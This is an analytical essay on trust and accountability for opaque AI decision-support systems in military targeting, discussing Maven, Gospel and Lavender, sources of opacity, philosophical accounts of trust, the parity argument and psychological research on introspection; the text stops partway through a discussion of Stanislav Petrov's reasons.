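# Trust and accountability for opaque decision-support systems in military command

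## Decision-support systems in a military headquarters, and how they are opaque

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a commander or staff assessments, rankings or recommendations, which a person then accepts or rejects. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for example to help air-defence crews detect objects in the sky. Programmers wrote the older systems rule by rule, but engineers train many of the newer ones on large datasets, often producing models whose workings nobody can follow. A system is opaque when the people relying on its output cannot follow the steps that produced it.

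Commanders relied on judgements they could not inspect long before they had decision-support software. Human analysts turn raw intelligence into assessments for a commander through reasoning that nobody else can observe. Headquarters still trust them, and can question or punish them when an assessment turns out badly. Whether software can be trusted on similar grounds depends a good deal on what it does in a headquarters and why it is hard to follow.

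Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems by whether they describe (collect and organise data), predict, or prescribe (propose a course of action). Many products do more than one of these. Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme, is an example of prediction. It reportedly ran records from Pakistan's mobile phone network through a machine-learning algorithm and scored people, with high scores for suspected couriers of terrorist groups. Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, explain that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, while one by a decision-support system kills only if a person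 acts on it.

### From a sensor to a commander's approval

Targeting doctrine varies between armed forces, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions into four phases: setting goals, developing targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Target nomination falls mostly in the second phase. Suppose a drone films a lorry unloading crates at the same warehouse three nights running.

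Without modern software, a person first has to notice a possible target. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some footage was never reviewed. An analyst who notices a lorry at a warehouse then has to find out whose it is. She may need intercepted calls, radar tracks or old reports, each on a separate system, and staff sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran the Pentagon's first large effort to change this, estimated that 97 per cent of the time went on gathering the data and 3 per cent on analysing it. The analyst then writes an assessment of what the warehouse is and how sure she is. Other staff fix its exact location, check that it is a lawful target, rank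 it against other targets and look for a unit that can hit it.

The people in this chain work from different information. The analyst has the raw material and knows what she discarded. The legal adviser (in US forces a judge advocate, a lawyer who works inside the command) has the target file, which contains the analyst's summary of the evidence and the harm that staff expect to civilians. The commander has a still shorter summary, a map and the lawyer's advice, yet is the one who answers for the strike. Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for keeping civilian casualties as low as feasible, whatever technology they use. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. A commander who approves a nomination therefore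 relies heavily on other people's judgement even when no computer is involved.

A computer-vision model, which finds objects in images, puts a yellow box around the lorry in the live video, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. The platform places the detection on a map with its other data; the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for the strike, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, can summarise the reporting, suggest courses of action and help write the document that goes up the chain of command. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays BBC interviews, describes US analysts feeding satellite and drone imagery into such models,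 which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

Decision-support systems change the material that people in a headquarters receive, but not their places on the organisation chart. The analyst begins with the objects that the detector marked, and may never look at a lorry it failed to mark. The commander's single page may contain sentences that no analyst wrote. The lawyer's work changes too. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that the American system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

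A single detection can lead to an attack. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha, with most of their surveillance trained on the compound. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, recounts that software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. He says they were driving home from work, and the US military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but a vehicle detector cannot determine whether the people inside are fighters.

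### The Maven Smart System

The software at Barisha came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with the analysis of drone video that no one was watching. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analytics company, replaced it. "Maven" now refers to a whole programme, including the computer-vision models. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which users see the detections, manage targets, plan operations and query language models. It also handles the paperwork for releasing intelligence to allies.

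Use of Maven has grown quickly. CSIS cites a reported figure of more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including reserves, the next month. Officials told Terrill's outlet that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. No staff could read that much, so most of those pages are read only by the software, which selects what staff see.

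The best-known figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Using Maven, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had a reputation as the most efficient in US history, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This is an impressive gain in efficiency, and Probasco reports that the corps's commander judged progress by how efficient targeting became. The comparison does not include how often either cell picked the wrong target. It is therefore not evidence for CSIS's claim that the system can speed up decisions without any sacrifice of rigour, though that claim may be true.

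Army leaders hope to go further and have firing units make a thousand good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided these decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

The largest use so far came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was running inside the platform. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that humans make the decisions and that AI does not make lethal ones. Both statements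 can be true, since a person can approve every target on a list that software drew up. It is harder to say how much the software added to the pace of the strikes. Manson, interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), has separate reporting that Maven was in use, but she cautions that the number of strikes need not be due to AI. Whether Maven contributed to a US strike on a school in the town of Minab is still disputed.

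Claude is no longer in the system. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in October 2026 a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have replaced Claude without disrupting operations (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar speaks as the supplier, but even if he is right, an officer who had spent the spring learning where one model tended to go wrong would have to start again with another, perhaps without any visible change on the screen.

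### Gospel and Lavender

The basic facts about Israel's systems are disputed. Most of what the public knows comes from two Israeli sister publications, +972 and Local Call, which described the Gospel in November 2023 and Lavender in April 2024. According to the later +972 article, archived in the AI Incident Database, the Gospel marks buildings that the army says militants operate from, while Lavender marks people. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) generates targets "almost automatically".

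The claims about Lavender are more serious. According to Fortune (2024), the system scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and it marked some 37,000. According to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war could adopt the lists without checking why the software had chosen a name or looking at the underlying intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The officers did this although they knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, roughly 3,700 names were wrong.

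All this rests on few sources. The Washington Times (2024) notes that the journalist, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers and that the Guardian's parallel story used the same six, so the Guardian's story is not independent confirmation. The Israeli military rejected the description in a statement preserved in a press report in the AI Incident Database. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, said that it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the rival accounts and cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, for the view that such tools are only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. RUSI's later commentary, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, concedes that nobody can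 fully check the reported claims unless the military opens its systems, but still interprets the evidence as suggesting that the military put speed before accuracy.

Despite their difference in tone, both accounts agree that software combined intelligence sources and produced information about individual suspects. They disagree about what happened between that output and the bombing. If officers examined the evidence for each name individually, Lavender was a decision-support system in the ordinary sense. If they spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was male, their approval was a formality and the software had in effect chosen the target. Determining which account is right would require records of how officers used Lavender, because its code would not reveal this.

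### Rules, classifiers and language models

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object that people argue about military AI as if it were one thing, when a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. The criticism that a system is opaque, for example, may apply to one type but not another.

The decision-support systems of the 1970s relied on hand-built decision trees, which are long chains of "if this, then that" rules. A rule-based program always gives the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues mention software that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. With 4,000 kg of fuel, a consumption of 2,000 kg an hour and a speed of 800 km an hour, the range is 4,000 ÷ 2,000 × 800 = 1,600 km. An officer who doubts the figure can redo the calculation on paper and find out which input was wrong. Checking a tree with thousands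 of branches is more tedious, but an engineer can still print the branches that led to any output and read them as the reasons for it.

A trained classifier learns to sort inputs into categories from labelled examples, instead of following rules that someone wrote. Engineers collect images with labels such as "lorry" and "not a lorry", and a training procedure adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The model computes a score *s* = *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the image and *w* the parameters, and the software draws its yellow box when *s* exceeds some threshold *t*. Engineers can examine the training images, look up every value in *w*, and measure how often the model errs on new images. They can also ask who chose *t*, which matters because a lower threshold yields more targets, including more false ones. If Lavender did score people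 from 1 to 100, somebody decided how high a score put a name on the list, and an investigator could question that decision without knowing how the model works internally. But engineers cannot read off why a particular image scored 0.87, because the score comes from a vast number of small calculations, few of which correspond to anything an analyst would recognise as a reason.

Language models are trained too, but they produce open-ended text and have no fixed task. A staff can keep the instructions it typed, the documents it supplied, the model's version number and the reply. It can check each statement in a drafted report against those documents, but it has no comparable way to check why the model ranked one target above another. If an officer asks for the reasons, the model generates more text by the same process, and the reasons it gives may not be the factors that produced the ranking.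 Language models are also harder to test, because an engineer can assemble ten thousand labelled pictures of lorries but has no equivalent collection for every question a headquarters might ask in a war.

Maven shows output from trained detectors and language models on the same screen as comparisons of distance and fuel, which may be simple arithmetic. An officer could get a complete explanation of why one aircraft ranks as closer than another, but no such explanation for the paragraph of text beside it.

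### Three sources of opacity

People can mean different things when they call a system a black box. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell drew useful distinctions between these meanings, which apply to a military headquarters with little change.

One source of opacity is secrecy. Some people could explain the system but are not allowed to, because the details are classified or belong to a company. Disclosing those details removes this kind of opacity. Probasco left the particulars of Maven out of her study because the system is still in operation, and CSIS worked partly from unpublished Palantir documents. Secrecy hinders outsiders who want to investigate a strike more than it hinders a commander with the right clearance.

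Another source of opacity is the user's lack of expertise. An infantry officer may be allowed to see the formula for a weapon's blast effects but not understand it, while an engineer in the same headquarters understands it easily. Training solves this, as does an adviser who can explain the formula.

The remaining source of opacity is the scale of a trained model. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are so many steps, and they depend on one another so heavily, that nobody can turn the whole computation into reasons a person could weigh. Training alone does not make a model opaque, since anyone can read a six-branch decision tree that an engineer has fitted to data.

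A hypothetical case separates the three. If a government declassified everything about the warehouse nomination, the contractors handed over their code, training data and parameters, and the engineers who built the models sat beside the commander, neither secrecy nor inexpertise would remain. The range calculation would then be wholly transparent, but the lorry detector would still be opaque. The engineers could run the image again, record every multiplication and reproduce the score exactly, yet they could explain only in fragments why the score was high. Part of this case is already real. Sankar says the models now serving the Pentagon include Nvidia's Nemotron, which is "open-weight", meaning that its maker publishes the parameters and anybody with suitable hardware can run and examine the model. Its users still have no way to follow how it arrives at a particular answer.

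Disclosure to experts does help. Engineers who know that a detector's training images came mostly from deserts can expect trouble in a forest and test for it. Users also learn about such weaknesses. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. They could notice the problem from the drop in performance, without tracing any output back through the model.

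## What trust in an analyst consists of, and the argument that human minds are opaque too

An analyst nominates a warehouse as a target and tells the commander that it holds ammunition. He approves the strike on her word. He may do so only because she is usually right, or also because he believes she is honest with him and careful in her work. Philosophers call depending on her for the first reason alone "reliance", and reserve "trust" for reliance that also credits the source with sincerity or good will.

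### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from reliance by how each can fail. Trust, she wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed but not let down, because they relied on his habits, not on his good will towards them.

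A commander counts on a lorry detector much as Kant's neighbours counted on his regular habits. If the detector marks a hay cart as a lorry, it has malfunctioned, but an analyst who recognises the hay cart and reports a lorry so that the nomination will go through has betrayed the commander. Most mistakes are presumably more ordinary. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers ignore Baier's words about being let down, but those words matter here because an analyst who skips a check at the end of a long shift lets the commander down without betraying him.

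People often rely on someone and trust them at the same time. Baier's customers, after a poisoning scare, rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and may also trust him to want them unharmed. A commander can likewise rely on the analyst's fear of a disciplinary hearing and also trust her honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, someone who monitors and constrains another person beyond a certain point trusts that person less. A headquarters that has a second analyst redo every assessment is therefore relying on its procedure more than on anyone's character. But few headquarters could redo everything, and the commander may never learn what was in the footage the analyst chose to discard.

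Philosophers disagree about whether good will is what distinguishes trust from mere reliance. People seem to trust strangers without assuming they have good will, and some writers propose moral integrity instead. Integrity fits the analyst better, because the commander needs her to be conscientious about the evidence but does not need to believe that she cares about him. A classifier has neither, so the comparison with software does not depend on which view is right.

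Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls trust justified when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy. A commander's trust in an analyst who has skilfully faked two years of results is justified but not well-grounded. If he trusts an excellent analyst because they went to the same school, his trust is well-grounded but not justified. A survey in which officers report that they trust a system therefore measures the officers' attitude, and is perhaps very weak evidence about the system.

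### Performance trust and moral trust

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a questionnaire for rating how trustworthy a person, robot or animal seems. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) has four items under each of four headings. "Reliable" and "capable" make up performance trust, while "sincere" and "ethical" make up moral trust. The items under "sincere", for example, are sincere, genuine, candid and authentic.

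The division into two is better supported than the division into four. Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, assigned 798 people to 32 versions of a study in which a robot's behaviour changed for better or worse on one of the four dimensions. The answers fitted two components best, one combining reliable with capable and the other combining ethical with sincere. The questionnaire's latest version has five dimensions, so the finer divisions are still changing.

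A commander can apply the four headings to the analyst. She is capable if she can tell an ammunition store from a grain store, and reliable if she can still do so in bad weather and at four in the morning. She is sincere if her assessment states what she believes, including her doubts. She is ethical if she mentions the family living behind the warehouse even though doing so may block the nomination.

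The lorry detector is capable if it finds lorries, and reliable if it keeps finding them when the weather changes. Engineers can measure both. Sincerity doesn't apply to a score of 0.87, because the detector has no private opinion that the score could misreport. Questions about sincerity apply to the people involved, such as the contractor who reported the detector's error rate or the officer who set its threshold. Questions about ethics apply to these people and can also apply to the design. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines a targeting system that finds enemy vehicles capably and reliably but never takes account of civilians nearby. A system with safeguards might strike less reliably but be more ethical. Wood concludes that a single rating of "trustworthiness" would hide this difference, which seems right. A headquarters that bought the first system on its detection rate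 alone would not find out that it ignores civilians.

### Calibrated trust, and where it runs out

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how often the source is right. Suppose the analyst has correctly assessed 90 of 100 buildings in open desert and 60 of 100 in towns, or 75 per cent overall. A commander who trusts her at that average rate everywhere will trust her too little in the desert and too much in the towns, so he needs her results for each kind of case. He can calibrate his trust in a classifier or a clock in the same way, because calibration concerns only performance.

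Checking calibration also requires someone to find out afterwards what was in the building, but some military judgements have no such fact to check against. Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that reliability is a sensible standard for a model that identifies enemy vehicles, since operators can in principle check an identification and have the model retrained. It works less well for a model that proposes plans or predicts what an enemy intends, because the best available plan may still fail, and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

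Pfaff proposes judging how well the whole team of people, models and procedures fits its environment, rather than judging the model alone. He would have the staff ask, in every decision cycle, whether the team is picking up the relevant information, whether its explanations are plausible in context, and whether it changes its view when events contradict it. He also cites an argument from a book by John Zerilli and colleagues that software can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it.

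Hypothetically, if a detector makes 10 errors in 1,000 images and an inattentive staff catches none, all 10 get through. If a worse detector makes 30 errors and an alert staff catches 24, only 6 get through. So Pfaff is right that a model's test score cannot replace an assessment of the headquarters. But he offers no way to measure fit instead, and an explanation can be plausible and wrong.

A human analyst's predictions can also be hard to score, such as her view of what an enemy general intends. Moral trust matters most where track records are thinnest, because the commander can still ask her to tell him what she really thinks and how unsure she is. A language model can produce a paragraph with the same hedges, but he has no comparable reason to take them as a report of real doubt.

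### The parity argument

Defenders of opaque software can point out that a commander cannot directly observe a human analyst's thinking either.

1. Commanders are justified in trusting their analysts.
2. Commanders cannot inspect an analyst's reasoning.
3. So inspecting a source's reasoning is not necessary for justified trust.
4. So opacity alone does not disqualify software.

The military form of this argument owes most to Molly Kovite's *I, Black Box* (2019). Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and a reserve major in the US Army's legal corps, was answering critics who assume that a soldier's superiors can find out why the soldier made a decision, but not why an algorithm did. Drawing on psychology experiments, she replies that people often don't know why they decided as they did and make up reasons afterwards.

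Her best-known case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to pass on a computer warning of an American nuclear attack. Petrov gave sensible reasons: an attack with only five missiles made little sense, the warning system was new, the message had passed its checks suspiciously fast, and ground radars had detected nothing. But he also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, and Kovite thinks this feeling probably drove the decision. She may be right, though nobody can establish it now. His stated reasons were useful even if they didn't drive the decision, because another officer could have asked the radar stations whether they had detected anything.

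Kovite also discusses the 2015 strike by a US gunship on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. A member of the gunship's crew had asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people were hostile. Kovite observes that this reply only restated what the speaker had already decided. But anyone who reads the exchange can see that the reason was bad, so Kunduz is better evidence that people reason badly under pressure than that their reasoning is hidden.

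Kovite herself does not take the fourth step. She concludes that *explainable* AI, software that can account for its own outputs, might be more transparent than people, and so easier to correct, if research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, succeeds. This is a reason to want better software, but it does not justify trusting opaque software as it stands.

### Whether software should meet a higher standard

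The general form of the argument comes from *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018), which deals mostly with civilian decisions such as bail, parole and loans. A judge's reasons for a sentence justify it to the people concerned without describing what went on in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues argue that software should provide the same sort of reasons, such as which factors counted most or what change would have altered the answer, and that demanding its inner workings as well applies a double standard. They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 wanted to keep systems with a substantial effect on someone's life out of use unless they could fully explain their decisions. Such a rule, in their view, could exclude the most accurate systems from the areas with most to gain.

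Zerilli and colleagues' position is less permissive than it may sound, because they want the standard to depend on the stakes. For high-stakes decisions, they would require both certification and regular monitoring of performance, whether a person or a machine decides. One of their examples is an official with authority to deploy armed forces, so targeting would presumably face their strictest regime. Part of their argument may not apply to targeting, however. When they argue that built-in bias is less of a problem in software than in people, they expressly exclude tools designed to harm groups of people, such as autonomous weapons. A system that nominates targets is close enough to a weapon that this part of the argument needs to be made separately for it.

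Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. This might partly explain why people hold software to a higher standard than humans, but it does not settle whether they should.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that people should, at least in some situations, demand more transparency from software than from human decision-makers. They begin with Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. The aircraft had a stability system that relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor failed, the system wrongly registered that the nose was too high and pushed it down. Explaining this as a reasonable response to a false belief, as one might explain a person's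 action, would leave out the most important fact, that a single faulty sensor could bring down the plane. Investigators have to examine the design to find such a fault, which they can usually do with software but not with a brain. Engineers who can choose a design are also more responsible for its results than anyone is for how another person's brain works. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that the stricter standard for software should be the default.

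Their other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes. A neural network that detects dogs in pictures might, for example, compute the quantity *x*₁⁷ × (1/*x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅, where each *x* is the colour of a pixel. That quantity may decide the answer, but it does not correspond to a reason like "it has four legs". So the network has no human-like reasons, or none that anyone can identify. Another program could supply an approximate reason in ordinary words, but users could not tell whether that reason was what actually produced the output. If this is right, the modest explanations that Zerilli and colleagues ask for are not always available, and in those cases people can only examine the system's design.

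The argument from design seems to me the better guide to procurement. An army that can find out how many sensors a system depends on has no excuse for not doing so. But the argument only supports demanding the information that is available. It does not show that nobody may rely on a classifier after examining its design and finding the rest impenetrable. The black-box argument has a problem too, because it leaves only the design to examine, and even a complete formula for the dog detector would not tell anyone whether to believe a particular answer.

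### What the parity argument leaves open

The third step of the parity argument follows from the first two, but the fourth follows only if it is read as a very weak claim. A guard can let a woman he recognises into a headquarters without a pass, so a pass is not necessary for entry. It doesn't follow that a stranger can get in without one. Similarly, if commanders are justified in trusting analysts whose reasoning they can't inspect, something other than inspection must justify that trust, and software may lack it. The argument refutes anyone who rejects a system purely because nobody can trace how it reaches its outputs, but it gives a commander no reason to rely on that system.

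One could also doubt the argument's first premise. Kovite describes a 2011 incident in Afghanistan in which US soldiers called in an air attack on what they took for armed men building a fighting position. The people they had seen were girls cutting grass with sickles. If people misjudge situations like this often enough, parity between people and software could be a reason to trust both less.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* offers one account of what might be missing. Hill grants that people are as opaque as software, but argues that human opacity is "stable, uniform, and safe" because people's hidden processes evolved slowly and resemble one another, so everybody knows roughly what to expect. Software changes fast, and its makers train it on different data for different goals, so its hidden processes may produce errors that no person would make. The Pentagon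 replaced Claude with several other models within a single year, which fits this description well. However, "safe" is a generous word for human judgement in wartime, as the grass-cutters show. Hill also concedes that the difference would disappear if there were one kind of AI that changed slowly and that people had observed long enough to find as predictable as a human being.

A commander might be justified in trusting an analyst because they have the same kind of mind. A commander who has worked a twelve-hour night shift can guess how a tired analyst goes wrong. The record she leaves might also justify trust, since her drafts, search history and emails may show an investigator what she looked at and whom she consulted, though not what she was thinking. A third possible justification is her track record, which is the most obvious one for software to match, at least where someone can check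 the answers.

The last candidate is the analyst's exposure to punishment, since she can lose her security clearance or her career. On Baier's account this supports reliance more than trust, because the commander is counting on the analyst's fear rather than her good will. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that it gives people any advantage over machines. They argue that machines need no incentive to behave well because no incentive can tempt them to behave badly. That argument addresses deterrence, but a headquarters may also want someone who must answer for mistakes.

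### An analyst who will not explain

An analyst usually offers several of these assurances at once and also gives reasons when asked, so it is hard to tell which of them the commander's trust depends on. Suppose an analyst has nominated 400 buildings over two years, and later evidence has shown that she was right about 380 of them, or 95 per cent. Her colleagues are right 80 per cent of the time. Tonight she nominates the warehouse and refuses to tell the commander why.

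On performance alone she is the best source he has, and her refusal to explain doesn't change her record on the 380 buildings. But it does damage moral trust, because being "sincere" includes being candid, and he may start to wonder whether she is protecting an informer or hiding a guess. If she told him instead that she had tried to put her reasons into words and couldn't, she would be candidly reporting a gut feeling like Petrov's. He could then go on trusting her in the full sense, even though he understood her no better. A classifier that outputs a score without reasons is neither being candid nor withholding anything, so the lack of reasons should neither offend nor reassure him.

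He also loses a practical way to check individual nominations. At 95 per cent accuracy, about one in every 20 of her nominations is wrong, and he cannot tell which from her record. If she had told him that she was relying on the crates in the drone film, he could have asked whether anyone had seen inside one. If she had told him that the tip came from a new informer, he would have known that tonight's case was unlike the 400 behind her record.

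I think the commander could reasonably act on the analyst's word alone if the warehouse closely resembled the buildings she had assessed before and somebody had independently checked those results. He would then be relying on her rather than trusting her, and he could rely on a classifier with the same record on the same kind of building for the same reason. If she had seldom assessed buildings like it, her 95 per cent would tell him little, and he should insist on an explanation or look for other evidence. He can order the analyst to explain herself and remove her if she won't, but with the classifier he can only look for other evidence.

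## Shared cognitive architecture and the value of explanations

On one view, a commander can predict how an analyst will reason, when she will be unsure and what mistakes she will make, because the two share a cognitive architecture, but he can predict none of this about a trained model. For example, he expects the analyst to hesitate when two reports conflict, and to be a little too quick to see lorries on a day when everyone is looking for them.

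This view makes four assumptions. Human minds have to be alike in the respects that matter for intelligence work. The commander has to understand his own mind well enough to use it as a guide to the analyst's. The errors he can foresee in this way have to include those that lead to bad strikes. Software has to go wrong in ways he would not foresee, since otherwise the analyst has no advantage over it.

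Everybody gets tired, and most people dislike contradicting a superior, so a commander can predict some of an analyst's behaviour from his own. But their minds are probably least alike where the analyst is most useful. After ten years of looking at radar images, she can recognise a missile launcher in what looks to him like a grey smudge. Knowing his own mind helps him foresee that she will be slower at the end of a shift, but not that she tends to confuse two types of launcher.

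People with similar minds also have similar biases. Kovite suggests how this worked in the 2011 attack on the girls cutting grass in Afghanistan, which came after a week of daily insurgent attacks on soldiers in the area. Recent and frightening events come to mind easily, so people overestimate how likely they are to recur, and people on edge tend to find evidence of the danger they expect. The commander who authorised the attack could presumably have understood the soldiers' mistake well, but he was badly placed to catch it because he was likely to make it too. Kovite expects a well-designed algorithm to weigh longer-term data instead. It might, but a model trained mainly on that week's reports would have the same bias.

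### What people know about their own reasoning

A commander may also have limited insight into his own reasoning. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 psychology students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". They then asked the students to name a detergent, expecting that pair to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but almost none mentioned a pair when asked to explain their answers. Instead, they gave reasons such as that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

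Some of these answers may have been true. If 10 per cent of students would have said "Tide" anyway, the cue made no difference to about half of those who said it, and those students may really have said it because their mothers bought it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may often have been right to name some other factor as more important. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But when they asked students directly whether the word pairs had influenced them, the answers bore little relation to the actual effects. For some words no student reported an influence, while for others many more students reported one than the cue had probably affected.

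Another of Nisbett and Wilson's results is harder to reconcile with the idea that people can predict one another because their minds work alike. They described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked how likely each cue was to affect each answer. These observers tended to agree with the students' own accounts, but both groups' judgements were slightly negatively correlated with the actual effects. So a commander might correctly predict how an analyst will explain her reasoning, and both could be wrong about what influenced it.

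In the same research, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. An analyst comparing four buildings on a screen could have a similar bias, and the commander would probably not think to ask about it.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to catch people explaining their choices with reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at once. Even counting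 cases where they said afterwards that something had been wrong, they detected no more than 26 per cent.

People who missed a swap usually explained their "choice" easily, and some praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found these explanations as confident and detailed as the ordinary ones. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. A computer analysis found very few differences in wording between their explanations of real choices and those of choices they had never made.

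The experiments show that a confident, detailed explanation is weak evidence that the speaker has named the real reason. However, choosing between two faces in a few seconds is very different from studying a warehouse for six hours, and an analyst would surely notice if someone replaced her warehouse with a school.

More recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, report five studies with a total of 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films that differed in nine attributes, such as size or plot quality. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two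 studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 means perfect agreement. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about influences that are noticeable and plausible, and the attributes of a home for rent are both. An analyst can probably report fairly well how much weight she gave to the lorries, the crates and an intercepted call, but she is less likely to know that she favoured the last building she looked at. The correlations may not carry over exactly to her work, because choosing a home is a matter of preference and whether a warehouse holds ammunition is a matter of fact.

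Morris and colleagues then recruited observers, showed them all the choices that a participant had made, and paid them for working out the weights accurately. The observers did worse than the participants themselves, even though they had the same kind of mind and a hundred examples to learn from. This suggests that a commander would do better to question his analyst than to rely on his ability to predict her.

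### Petrov's reasons and his gut feeling

Petrov was right not to report the apparent attack in 1983, because his warning system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. His four stated reasons and his gut feeling explain different parts of what he did.

Petrov's best-known reason for judging the alarm false was that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He had never met the American planners, but he could predict their behavior by asking what someone in their position would do. He could not have got this prediction from analyzing the satellite data. It also let him distinguish a false alarm from a real attack, which he expected to be much larger.

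The warning system would have been just as new on the night of a real attack, so its newness did not help distinguish a real attack from a false alarm. It explains why Petrov was ready to doubt any warning, but not why he doubted this one. The message had passed its checks suspiciously quickly, which did suggest a fault in that particular message. The silence of the ground radars was evidence of a false alarm only if missiles should already have come into their view, which another officer could have worked out.

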